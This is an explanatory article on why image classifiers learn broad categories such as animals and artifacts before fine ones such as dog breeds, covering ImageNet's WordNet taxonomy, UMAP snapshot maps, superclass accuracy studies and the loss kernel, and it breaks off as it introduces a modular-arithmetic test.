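# How image classifiers learn broad categories before fine ones, and what snapshots of training can show

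## Checkpoints, the ImageNet taxonomy and maps of images

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture a probability for every label on a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) until the right label gets most of the probability. Classifiers tend to learn distinctions in the same order, separating animals from manufactured objects early, dogs from other animals later, and single breeds of dog later still. Researchers follow this by saving copies of the network during training and checking which pictures each copy treats as similar. Some plot the results as a series of two-dimensional maps, one per copy, in which a single cloud of images gradually separates into groups such as dogs, birds and cars.

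In 2004, before modern image classifiers, the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland described a simulation in which a small multilayer network learned to predict the properties of animals and plants. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) reprints the map of that network's internal states over training. In it, animals separate from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items from each other. The map uses multidimensional scaling, which arranges points so that the distances on the page match the measured distances as closely as possible.

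That network was trained on targets that overlap for related items, unlike the labels of an ordinary image classifier. Saxe and colleagues illustrate the task with four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The canary and the salmon share the property "can move", the two plants lack it, and each item also has one property of its own. The correct answers for the canary and the salmon therefore overlap, so the targets already separate animals from plants. There is a fairly clean mathematical explanation for why simple networks learn this broad distinction first.

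### What the labels contain

Write $f_h(x;\theta)$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to class $h$ when it receives image $x$. A class here means one of the labels in training, such as one breed of dog. The correct answer comes as a one-hot label: a list with one entry per class, in which the right class has a 1 and every other class a 0. Training tries to lower the cross-entropy loss,

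$$L(x) = -\sum_{h} y_h(x)\,\log f_h(x;\theta),$$

where $y_h(x)$ is the one-hot entry for class $h$. All terms but one vanish, which leaves minus the logarithm of the probability on the right class.

Suppose a picture shows a Norfolk terrier and the network gives that class a probability of 0.3. The loss is about 1.2, whether the remaining 0.7 goes to the Norwich terrier, which most people could not tell apart from the Norfolk, or to a container ship. Any two one-hot labels are also the same distance apart, $\sqrt{2}$. The labels don't mark two dog breeds as related, so if a network groups the breeds together, the grouping has to come from the pictures and from how the network and its training procedure respond to them.

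Relations between classes have to be added to the labels deliberately. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does this for one kind of classifier by looking up the ancestors of each class in a taxonomy and tagging every image with whichever of 55 broad concepts (such as plant, tool and vehicle) apply to it. The networks whose learning order is discussed here mostly get no such tags.

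### Checkpoints, representations and similarity

At each training step, the network processes a batch of images, and the training program computes the loss and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. An epoch is one pass through all the training images. The standard ImageNet training set has 1,281,167 images, so with 256 images per step, an epoch takes about 5,000 steps.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights at a known point in training. Some researchers number their checkpoints by step and others by epoch, which matters at the start of training. If a study's earliest checkpoint comes after one full epoch, there is no record of the first few thousand steps, and if the broadest categories separate within those steps, they will already be separate in that checkpoint.

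Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, and that list is the layer's representation of the image. Researchers most often study the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the penultimate representation of an image, the score of class $c$ is

$$\langle \mathbf{w}_c, \mathbf{h}\rangle + b_c,$$

a weighted sum of the entries of $\mathbf{h}$ plus a constant, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer. This last operation is so simple that whatever the network needs for telling its classes apart must already be present in $\mathbf{h}$, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

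The direct way to measure how similar two images are to a checkpoint is to run both through the network and compare their representations, using either the Euclidean distance or the angle between them. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) proposes using the weights instead. The method perturbs a trained network's weights slightly, many times over, in ways that keep its overall loss low, and records the loss on each image every time. Two images count as similar if their losses rise and fall together. If the correlation between their losses is $R$, the distance between the images is $1-R$, so images whose losses are perfectly correlated are at distance zero.

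These measure different things, since two pictures could have similar representations and still depend on different weights. Adam and colleagues call the relation between the two kinds of similarity an open question. If both measures showed the same order of categories, that would therefore be stronger evidence than agreement between two studies that used the same measure.

### A thousand classes in a tree of nouns

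Most of this research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs organised according to WordNet, a lexical database of English. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into sets called synsets, and links each noun synset to broader ones (its hypernyms) and narrower ones (its hyponyms). The synset for "dog", for example, is a hypernym of the one for "bulldog". Because ImageNet's classes are synsets, they represent meanings rather than words, so the same word can name two classes. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the example of "crane", which names one class for the bird and another for the machine.

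*Linking ImageNet WordNet Synsets with Wikidata* (2018) gives the size of the full ImageNet database as 14,197,122 images under 21,841 synsets. Classifiers usually train on a subset of 1,000 classes chosen by the organisers of an annual image-recognition competition. In the first year, the organisers drew synsets at random and then removed obscure ones by hand. They made further changes later, and the list has stayed the same since 2012. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), they chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another. "Dog" and "animal" are higher up the tree, so neither is a label. Researchers group the classes under such a node into a superclass afterwards.

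The list is also lopsided. More than 100 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, while only three fall in the "person" branch (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes this imbalance and says the reasons for the exact choice of classes are not entirely clear. No single label relates one breed to another, but the network still gets a great deal of practice on dogs. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) suggests that this kind of repetition is why networks learn broad categories early, because features that many classes share appear more often and the parts of the network that detect them get more training.

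Malashin and colleagues also supply a coarse division that is useful for measuring the order in which classifiers learn categories. Their simplified WordNet tree has nine synsets at its top level, and most ImageNet classes fall under two of them, artifacts (522 classes) and animals (398). Malashin and colleagues pool the other seven into a third group of 80 classes, with 42 miscellaneous classes, 16 natural objects, 10 geological formations, 7 fungi, 3 kinds of people, 2 plants and no sports. Only the two large groups are categories in the ordinary sense, because members of the third, such as valleys and mushrooms, have little in common beyond being neither artifacts nor animals.

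A network that picked classes uniformly at random would still land in the correct one of the three groups about 44% of the time ($0.522^2 + 0.398^2 + 0.08^2$), so scores on this split need a baseline. Malashin and colleagues use random superclasses, which are three groups of the same sizes filled with randomly chosen classes. Any advantage of the real groups over the random ones can't come from group size.

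WordNet's hierarchy is a convention, and it is uneven. One level below "animal", the simplified tree divides the 398 animal classes into 207 chordates, 123 domestic animals, 61 invertebrates and 7 game birds, although domestic animals such as dogs and cats are chordates too. Some branches are much deeper than others, and *Visual Concept Ontology for Image Annotations* (2014) points out that this makes it hard to quantify how closely two synsets are related. In the full WordNet graph, a synset can also have several parents. Malashin and colleagues use the simplified tree when they need each class to belong to exactly one superclass, and the full graph when they measure path lengths between classes. When a network's groupings disagree with WordNet, the problem may therefore be in either one.

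### How UMAP draws a map

Ten thousand images have about 50 million pairwise distances, too many to inspect directly. The usual way to visualise them is UMAP (Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection). As McInnes, Healy and Melville explain in *UMAP* (2018), the method first builds a graph that links each point to its near neighbours, then searches for a layout of that graph in a few dimensions.

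**Nearest neighbours.** For each image $x_i$, UMAP finds the $k$ other images closest to it under some distance $d$. The user chooses $k$ and $d$. Any measure of dissimilarity can serve as $d$, so UMAP can map images using distances between their penultimate representations or the $1-R$ distances of the loss kernel.

**Local scaling.** UMAP then gives each image its own ruler. Let $\rho_i$ be the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour (leaving out exact duplicates at distance zero). The link from $x_i$ to a neighbour $x_j$ gets the weight

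$$A_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-\max(0,\; d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

and the program picks $\sigma_i$ so that the $k$ weights leaving $x_i$ add up to $\log_2 k$. The nearest neighbour always has weight 1, and the weights of the others fall off with distance.

For example, if $k=4$ and an image's neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights have to sum to 2, which gives $\sigma_i \approx 1.64$ and weights of 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. If the distances were 10, 20, 30 and 40, $\sigma_i$ would be ten times larger and the weights would be the same. Distances of 101, 102, 103 and 104 would also give these weights. A tight group and a loose group can therefore get identical weights, and an image far from all others still gets a link of weight 1 to its nearest neighbour. McInnes and colleagues designed the method this way because their theory assumes that the data spread evenly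 over a curved surface, and measuring distances on a separate scale for each image makes that assumption approximately true.

**A symmetric graph.** The weights so far have a direction, and $x_j$ may be among the neighbours of $x_i$ without the reverse being true. UMAP merges the two directions by

$$B = A + A^{\top} - A \circ A^{\top},$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. For a single pair this is $B_{ij} = A_{ij} + A_{ji} - A_{ij}A_{ji}$, the probability that at least one of two links exists if one treats the two weights as independent probabilities. With a weight of 0.54 in one direction and nothing in the other, the merged weight stays at 0.54; with 0.54 both ways it rises to about 0.79. One-sided links survive at full value, in other words. umap-learn's *UMAP API Guide*, the documentation of the standard software, lists this union as the default and lets users shift towards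 an intersection, which would drop one-sided links.

**The layout.** Each image now needs a position $y_i$ on the map. The program can start from random positions, but it usually starts from a rough layout that it computes from the graph. It measures how strongly the map connects two images by

$$v_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^{2\beta}},$$

which is 1 for two points in the same place and drops towards 0 as they move apart. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on a setting for how closely points may pack. The program then moves the points so as to reduce

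$$-\sum_{i<j}\Big[B_{ij}\log v_{ij} + (1-B_{ij})\log(1-v_{ij})\Big].$$

The first term shrinks when strongly linked images move closer, so it pulls them together. The second shrinks when weakly linked or unlinked images move apart, so it pushes them away from each other. Computing the push for every pair would take too long, so the program picks links at random, with probability proportional to their weights. For each link, it pulls the two images together and pushes one of them away from a few randomly chosen images. It repeats this with smaller and smaller moves until the layout settles.

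UMAP's setting $k$ matters most for the question of broad and fine categories. McInnes and colleagues write that a small $k$ preserves fine detail but loses the large-scale picture, and a large $k$ does the opposite. A small $k$ can also show detail that isn't real. When they ran UMAP on random points from a uniformly filled cube of colours, which has no clusters, low values of $k$ made chance variation in the sample look like structure.

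With ImageNet, the trade-off affects some levels of the taxonomy more than others. A sample of 10,000 validation images contains on average ten per class. At $k=30$, for example, an image of one dog breed has only about nine others of its breed in the sample, so most of its neighbours must come from other classes. But the sample has over 1,000 images of dogs, so all 30 neighbours can easily be dogs. A map at that setting may well show dogs as a group while blurring breeds that the network can already distinguish.

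Like UMAP, the older technique t-SNE favours near neighbours over long distances. According to *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025), t-SNE expresses similarity through probability distributions, while UMAP builds a weighted neighbour graph.

A snapshot embedding is a map of this kind for one checkpoint, and a series of them shows the same images at successive checkpoints. Adam and colleagues keep the UMAP settings fixed across the series, which removes one source of spurious change. Others remain because UMAP's layouts are partly random and can distort the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them.

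### Three senses in which a category has formed

The claim that a network "has the category of dogs" by a certain checkpoint could mean at least three things, which can become true at different times.

Saying that a network has learned the category "dog" could mean that a readout can tell dogs from everything else. The simplest readout is the network's own answer, traced up the WordNet tree. If the network mistakes a terrier for a spaniel, it is wrong about the class but right about the superclass. Researchers can also train a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the network's representation as input and computes only weighted sums. If a single direction in the representation separates dogs from everything else, a probe can find it, even if the other directions track something unrelated, such as background colour. A good probe score does not show whether the network itself uses the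 distinction.

Learning the category "dog" could mean that images of dogs become each other's neighbours more often than chance. This depends on overall similarity, so a single direction that separates dogs from other images isn't enough if differences along other directions outweigh it. Adam and colleagues measure it by taxonomic lift, which is how often an image's nearest neighbours share a node of the taxonomy with it, divided by how often random pairs do. A lift of 1 is chance level. The maximum lift depends on the size of the category. Animals make up about 40% of the classes, so even if every neighbour of every animal were another animal, the lift would be only 2.5. For a group of 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the maximum is 10. This makes raw lifts hard to compare between broad and narrow categories, and a higher lift for dogs than for animals does not show that dogs are the better-formed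 group.

It could also mean that dogs appear as a distinct cluster on a map, with a visible gap around them. This usually requires more than an excess of dog neighbours. If 60% of an animal's neighbours are animals and chance would give 40%, the lift is 1.5, but many links still cross the boundary, and the layout will tend to produce a gradient with no clear edge. Whether dogs form a distinct cluster also depends on $k$, the packing setting and the viewer's judgement, which are not properties of the network.

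So a researcher who uses a probe will often date a category earlier than one who waits for a cluster, and both can be right about the same network. Even under a single definition of when a category is learned, the date depends on the threshold the researcher chooses, because accuracy, lift and the width of a gap all tend to grow gradually.

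## Evidence from errors and accuracy during training

A classifier's errors are the simplest evidence of the order in which it learns categories, because collecting them requires no access to the network's internals. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) tracked the errors made during training by AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition. After one epoch, the errors already formed large blocks that matched broad groups of classes.

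### How to read a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each possible answer. Here is an invented one, for a network tested on 50 images of each of four classes:

| True class | Norfolk terrier | Norwich terrier | Container ship | Fire engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk terrier | 20 | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| Norwich terrier | 22 | 21 | 4 | 3 |
| Container ship | 2 | 3 | 25 | 20 |
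| Fire engine | 3 | 2 | 17 | 28 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 94 out of 200, so the accuracy is 47%. Of the 106 errors, 83 lie in the two-by-two blocks at the top left and bottom right, where the network confused the two terriers or the two vehicles. In the other 23, it confused a dog with a vehicle. If the errors were spread evenly over the three wrong classes, about 35 would lie in these blocks and 71 outside them.

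The blocks in the confusion matrix are visible only because related classes are next to each other. If the classes were in random order, the same errors would look scattered. The ImageNet matrix has a million cells for 50,000 validation images, so most cells are empty and the order of the classes matters a great deal. Alsallakh and colleagues leave out the diagonal, because its high counts would make the errors hard to see, and offer a logarithmic colour scale that keeps rare confusions visible.

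Researchers can take the order of the classes in a confusion matrix from WordNet, or they can let an algorithm place frequently confused classes side by side. The algorithm fits its order to the errors, so the blocks it finds may be partly due to chance. WordNet's order avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the errors. Alsallakh and colleagues tried both on published, fully trained networks. The algorithm's order gave two main blocks, natural objects and artifacts, which contained more than 98% of all errors, and the WordNet order showed the same grouping.

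AlexNet's confusion matrix showed a split between natural objects and artifacts after the first epoch. After the second, the split was sharper, and smaller groups had appeared inside the two blocks. After the last epoch, there were fewer errors, and most were within narrow groups. AlexNet could separate dogs from other classes, for example, but still often confused certain types of dog.

This is good evidence that classifiers learn something broad early, but it is mostly visual. *ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) points out that the confusion matrix was not designed for comparisons over time, and the viewer has to judge by eye how much clearer one set of blocks is than another. Many errors will also fall inside large blocks by chance. Measuring how much of the pattern is real requires a number for each checkpoint and a baseline to compare it with.

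### Moving the answers up the tree

Malashin and colleagues provide both. They trained networks on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes without changing the training procedure. At each epoch, they took the network's top prediction for every validation image, used the WordNet tree to find that class's superclass, and checked whether the true class had the same one. In the invented example above, this raises accuracy from 47% to 88.5%, because the 83 errors inside the blocks count as correct.

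The method uses only the top answer, which can hide some of what a network has learned. Suppose a network gives a picture of a terrier a probability of 0.25 for "container ship" and 0.15 for each of five terrier breeds. The method counts the image as wrong even at the broad level, because the top answer is a man-made object, although the network put three quarters of its probability on animals. *Harnessing Superclasses for Learning from Hierarchical Databases* (2024) instead adds up the probabilities within each superclass, which would count this image as correct. Early in training, when the network has low confidence on almost every image, using only the top answer may well understate how well it distinguishes broad categories.

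The main comparison uses the three top-level groups (artifacts, animals and others) and their random counterparts. The table gives the final accuracies that Malashin and colleagues report for four networks. ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V3 are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the picture. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and learns how to combine information between them. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

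| Network | Classes | Real superclasses | Random superclasses | Errors inside the right real superclass | Errors inside the right random superclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 97.7% | 87.6% | 89% | 41% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 96.3% | 83% | 88% | 44% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.6% | 97.1% | 86.3% | 88% | 44% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 75.6% | 97.2% | 86.3% | 89% | 44% |

Out of 1,000 typical validation images, ResNet-50 assigns the correct class to 790 and the correct superclass to 977. Of its 210 errors, 187 (89%) therefore stay within the correct superclass. If the wrong answers had fallen on classes at random, about 92 (44%) would have stayed within the correct superclass because of the superclass sizes alone.

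The 89% is well below the 98% that Alsallakh and colleagues found with two blocks. Much of the gap probably comes from the different groupings. An ordering fitted to the errors can put a class next to those the network most often confuses it with, but errors on classes in WordNet's mixed third group need not stay inside that group.

Some errors inside a superclass also come from the labels. Alsallakh and colleagues found problems with the choice of about 5% of the ImageNet classes, including pairs that mean the same thing ("sunglass" and "sunglasses") and pairs in which one class is a kind of the other ("bolete" and "mushroom"). Training cannot properly separate such pairs, so the final share of errors inside a superclass somewhat overstates the network's difficulty with fine distinctions.

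### Measuring speed

Final accuracies can't show which distinctions came first. To compare speeds, Malashin and colleagues divide the accuracy at each epoch by the best accuracy that the network reaches for the same set of labels. With $A(\mathcal X,t)$ for the accuracy on label set $\mathcal X$ after $t$ epochs, and $T$ for the epoch with the highest accuracy, the relative accuracy is

$$A_R(\mathcal X,t)=\frac{A(\mathcal X,t)}{A(\mathcal X,T)}.$$

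They then count the epochs until this ratio reaches 0.95. ResNet-50 took 6 epochs for the three real superclasses and 64 for the three random ones. The required accuracy was also higher for the real superclasses, about 92.8% compared with 83.2% for the random ones.

An accuracy of 83.2% on random groups corresponds to a class accuracy of about 70%. The network hadn't yet reached that class accuracy at epoch 6, so at least 30% of its answers were wrong. Only about 7% of its answers had the wrong superclass, so at least three quarters of its errors were already inside the right superclass, compared with 89% at the end of training.

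The same pattern holds further down the tree. Malashin and colleagues repeated the count for ResNet-50 with finer groups, and with animal images only:

| Superclasses | Epochs for real ones | Epochs for random ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3, all classes | 6 | 64 |
| 7, all classes | 25 | 109 |
| 72, all classes | 31 | 114 |
| 2, animals only | 6 | 46 |
| 4, animals only | 13 | 105 |
| 7, animals only | 20 | 109 |
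| 18, animals only | 48 | 114 |

The 72 superclasses come from one level of the WordNet tree without merging by hand, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers combined small groups. The 18 animal superclasses, which include "terrier", "reptile" and "domestic cat", hold 22 classes each on average. They bear most directly on the claim that a network recognises a kind of dog before single breeds, and they still lead their random counterparts by a wide margin.

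However, the table shows the network reaching the threshold for two levels at epoch 6: the split into animals, artifacts and others, and the coarsest split of the animals. Either the two levels develop together or measuring once per epoch is too coarse to separate them. At 256 images per step, one epoch of ImageNet is about 5,000 steps, so the network could learn one level well before the other and both would still appear at the same epoch.

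ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 converge on real superclasses at about the same rate, but ResNet-50 takes longer on fine classes and on random groups (114 epochs against 88 for 72 random groups). ResNet-50 still ends up much better at the superclasses. ResNet-18 makes about 61% more superclass errors than ResNet-50 and 44% more class errors, so broad categories can't simply be those that are easy enough for a small network to master. Malashin and colleagues raise this as a caution for their own explanation, that networks learn broad categories early because the features are simple and frequent.

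Malashin and colleagues trained ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer for 200 epochs, with a learning rate (the size of each weight change) that fell gradually towards the end. A shorter run or a different schedule could change every epoch count in the table. The comparison between real and random groups is more reliable, because both use the same answers from the same checkpoints.

### Whether broad categories are merely easier to guess

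Sorting images into three categories is easier than sorting them into a thousand, so a network would be more accurate on broad categories even if it learned every distinction at the same speed. *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?* (2022) reports an accuracy of 96.52% for a network that sorts images into ten superclasses and 71.18% for one that sorts them into the 253 classes below. *Harnessing Superclasses for Learning from Hierarchical Databases* also finds that accuracy approaches 100% as the groups become very coarse.

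The random superclasses deal with guessing. If a network gets the class right with probability $P_{\mathcal H}$, and random group $r$ contains a share $p_r$ of the images, the probability of getting the random group right is

$$P_{\mathcal R}=P_{\mathcal H}+(1-P_{\mathcal H})\sum_r p_r^2.$$

A network gets the group right when it predicts either the right class or a wrong class from the same group. Its expected group accuracy is therefore its class accuracy plus its error rate times the chance that a wrong prediction falls in the right group. For ResNet-50 this gives $0.79+0.21\times0.437$, or 88.2%, close to the 87.6% that Malashin and colleagues measured. They find that the formula works well except at the very start of training, when an untrained network's predictions are far from uniform.

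To take guessing out altogether, they also define a relative gain, which compares the progress beyond guessing at one epoch with the most the network ever makes. For a given set of labels, let $A_t$ be the accuracy at epoch $t$, $A_T$ the best accuracy and $B$ the accuracy of random guessing. The gain is

$$G_R=\frac{A_t-B}{A_T-B}.$$ For random groups, $B$ is $\sum_r p_r^2$. Substituting the formula above, the common factor $1-\sum_r p_r^2$ cancels and leaves $P_{\mathcal H}(t)/P_{\mathcal H}(T)$, the relative accuracy of the classes themselves. In other words, accuracy on random superclasses is class accuracy on a different scale, with the same bonus for guessing that the real superclasses get. The measured curves for classes and random groups do coincide, and the curve for real superclasses rises well ahead of them. At epoch 6 the real groups had made about 91% of their eventual gain over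 chance.

Guessing explains part of the speed-up. The count for random groups falls from 114 epochs with 72 groups to 64 with three, even though the network is the same. Comparing three real superclasses with the 1,000 classes would mistakenly attribute this part of the speed-up to the network also. But guessing can't explain the remaining difference between 64 epochs and 6.

The threshold is also somewhat suspect. When ResNet-50 reaches 95% of its best accuracy on real superclasses, at epoch 6, it still gets about 7.2% of images wrong, roughly three times its final 2.3%. When it reaches the same threshold on random superclasses, at epoch 64, its error is 16.8%, only about 1.35 times the final 12.4%. Relative to its final error, the network therefore has further to improve on the real superclasses when it reaches the threshold than on the random ones.

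Malashin and colleagues plot this quantity too. If $e_t$ is the share of wrong answers at epoch $t$ and $e_T$ the share at the end of training, their residual relative error is

$$E_R=\frac{e_t}{e_T}-1.$$ For the first 10 to 20 epochs it is much higher for real superclasses than for the other two sets of labels. After that, all three have similar values. Accuracy on the broad groups never quite stops improving until training ends. So the network makes most of its progress on broad distinctions early, but it doesn't finish them and then turn to the fine ones.

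The control also doesn't show whether the network learns the real groups early because of their place in the taxonomy or because their members look alike, since shuffling the classes removes both. Animals share fur, eyes and outdoor backgrounds, so a network could separate them early by appearance alone, without representing the meaning of "animal". A better control would group classes that look alike but are far apart in WordNet. If the network learned those groups early too, the order would follow appearance rather than the taxonomy.

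Some errors already suggest this. In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes on an intermediate layer often mistook flatfish for men, but not the reverse. Many of the flatfish pictures show an angler holding up a catch. The researchers also found that maples were mistaken for oaks because of colour, as the maples mostly had autumn leaves and the oaks green ones. When they recoloured the leaves of one misclassified maple, it was recognised correctly.

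### Smaller images and text

CIFAR-100 is a set of 60,000 small images in 100 classes, officially grouped into 20 superclasses of five classes each. Malashin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on it to 77% accuracy and again saw real superclasses pull ahead of random ones. The lead was smaller than on ImageNet and clearest on the training images, where the estimates are less noisy. They attribute the smaller lead to the superclasses being small and loosely defined. Two of them, for example, are named "vehicles 1" and "vehicles 2".

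Fröhlich and colleagues give some support to that explanation. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and measured how far its errors stayed within given groups of classes, using a coefficient that is 1 when no error leaves its group and 0 when errors cross groups as often as expected by chance. The score for the official superclasses rose during training but stayed low, partly because they split mammals into several groups, such as small mammals and large carnivores, and the network confuses mammals from different groups. Splitting the classes into natural and man-made gave a fairly high score after only one epoch, and six intuitive groups, including land animals and plants and fungi, scored almost as high. Random groups stayed near zero.

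That first checkpoint is very early in training. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so with a batch size of 1,024 an epoch is only about 49 steps. The network's accuracy was just 3.14%, but when it mistook one class for another, the two already tended to be both natural or both man-made.

Errors at such an early checkpoint are also hard to interpret. A large share of the wrong answers fell into a few classes, chiefly "computer keyboard", "sea" and "possum". When Fröhlich and colleagues changed the order of the training images but kept the same starting weights, "road" replaced "sea" and "bear" replaced "possum". The specific confusions therefore depend partly on which images came first or last, and a block in a single early confusion matrix could too. Repeating the run with several data orders would show which blocks persist.

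*Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) divides the errors of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 into a part from choosing between superclasses and a part from choosing within them. The within-superclass share rises from 0.68 to 0.74 over training. This increase is consistent with a broad-to-fine order, but it is modest, as one might expect given that the network only partly follows these groupings.

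Malashin and colleagues also tried text. They took BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and trained it further to sort encyclopedia entries from the DBPedia dataset into 14 classes, such as athlete, album and village. Grouping the classes into five superclasses reduced the error from 0.67% to 0.37%, compared with 0.48% for random groups, and the gap appeared in the early steps. This is weaker evidence than the image results because there were very few errors and BERT had probably learned to distinguish classes such as album and village before the experiment.

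### A test of image frequencies

One possible explanation is that broad categories need only the coarse content of a picture. Low image frequencies carry large patches of light and colour, while high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. A blurred photograph of an animal keeps the low frequencies, and viewers can often still tell that it shows an animal but not which breed. Neural networks also tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, which is known as the frequency principle. Perhaps a network first learns to use low image frequencies, gets the broad categories from them, and adds the fine detail later.

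Malashin and colleagues tested whether early recognition relies on low frequencies by blurring the validation images to different degrees and running them through an early and a late checkpoint of each model (epochs 10 and 195 for ResNet-50, epochs 5 and 140 for the vision transformer). They compared each checkpoint's accuracy on blurred images with its accuracy on sharp ones. If early recognition did rely on low frequencies, blur should have reduced accuracy less at the early checkpoints than at the late ones, especially for superclasses. They found no such tendency for either superclasses or classes.

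The result counts against the simple version of the explanation, but the network could have relied on low frequencies only in the first few epochs, before the test at epoch 10. ResNet-50 had already passed its threshold for the three broad groups at epoch 6. The result also does not test the frequency principle in its general form, which concerns how quickly the network's output changes as the whole list of pixel values changes. This is different from the sharpness of a picture, and Malashin and colleagues note that it is very hard to measure for data with so many dimensions.

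### Outputs and the arrangement behind them

The evidence so far comes from the network's answers, which show only which class got the highest score. ResNet-50 could reach 97.7% accuracy on the three superclasses with all the animal images in one compact region of the representation, or with them in dozens of separate clumps, as long as the last layer gives some animal class the highest score in each clump. A nearest-neighbour measure or a map might look quite different in the two cases. This is why Malashin and colleagues also measured distances between representations and compared layers.

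Errors also become less informative as they grow rare. Fröhlich and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs. By the end, it classified almost every training image correctly, and the graph of its confusions was barely interpretable. When no errors are left, the confusion matrix is diagonal whether the network represents Norfolk terriers as similar to Norwich terriers or as different from them as from container ships.

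## Evidence from maps of the loss kernel

The loss kernel compares images by how their losses change together when the weights are perturbed. Unlike a confusion matrix, it remains informative when a network makes no errors, because every image still has a loss. Adam and colleagues used it to draw maps at five points in the training of one ImageNet classifier. On those maps, a rough division between animals and things appears before a cluster of dogs, which appears before most smaller groups.

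### How the loss kernel works

Let $\theta^*$ be the weights at a checkpoint, and $L(x;\theta)$ the loss on image $x$ under some nearby weights $\theta$. The loss kernel is the covariance of two images' losses,

$$K(x,x')=\mathrm{Cov}_{\theta\sim p}\big[L(x;\theta),\,L(x';\theta)\big],$$

where $p$ is a probability distribution over disturbed weights. Some images have losses that swing much more than others, and these would dominate the covariance. Dividing by the size of the swings gives the correlation

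$$R(x,x')=\frac{K(x,x')}{\sqrt{K(x,x)\,K(x',x')}},$$

and UMAP receives $1-R$ as the distance.

Suppose four disturbed copies of a network have losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 on a Norfolk terrier, 0.4, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.9 on a Norwich terrier, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 on a container ship. The two terriers' losses rise and fall almost together, so $R$ is about 0.998 and their distance is about 0.002. Between the Norfolk terrier and the ship, $R$ is about −0.32 and the distance is about 1.32. Images with uncorrelated losses are at distance 1, and the largest possible distance is 2.

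The choice of $p$ matters a lot. Adam and colleagues use

$$p(\theta)\propto\exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,\bar L(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss on the training set. The first term favours weights that keep this average low, and the number $n\beta$ sets how strongly. The second term keeps the weights close to the checkpoint. Its strength $\gamma$, the localisation strength, determines how far they can wander. If the training loss were completely flat, each weight would vary around its checkpoint value with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$, which is 0.1 for $\gamma=100$ and about 0.016 for $\gamma=4{,}000$.

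Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large network, so Adam and colleagues draw samples from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. At each step the program updates the weights by

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,g_t+\gamma(\theta_t-\theta^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\xi_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) averaged over a small batch of training images, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and $\xi_t$ is random noise. The gradient pushes the weights towards lower loss, the middle term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving.

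For the main ImageNet result, Adam and colleagues ran 15 independent chains of such steps with $\epsilon=5\times10^{-5}$, $n\beta=20$ and $\gamma=4{,}000$. They discarded the first 100 steps of each chain and kept the next 500. This gave 7,500 disturbed versions of the network, and they recorded each one's loss on 10,000 validation images. The computation took three hours on four A100 GPUs.

Successive versions resemble each other because each step removes only about 10% ($\epsilon\gamma/2$) of the distance back to the checkpoint. A rough calculation that treats the losses as simple functions of the weights gives a sampling error of about 0.04 for the correlation between two unrelated images. This error is small compared with a correlation of 0.5. But if an image had no real relation to any of the other 9,999, its 30 highest correlations would still be about 0.1 or more by chance, and UMAP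 would link it to those 30 images. Chance therefore affects the choice of neighbours more where the real correlations are weak, as they may well be early in training.

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the same covariance to estimate how training images affect a network's loss on other images. They warn that sampling accurately from such distributions is notoriously difficult and that the sampler may have a systematic bias. They also say there is not yet a rigorous way to choose $\beta$ and $\gamma$. More computing time can't settle that choice, because the two numbers help define what the sampler is supposed to measure.

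### A test with a known answer

Before turning to images, Adam and colleagues tested the kernel on a network for which theory predicts the result. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks, until it got every training example right. They then computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task.

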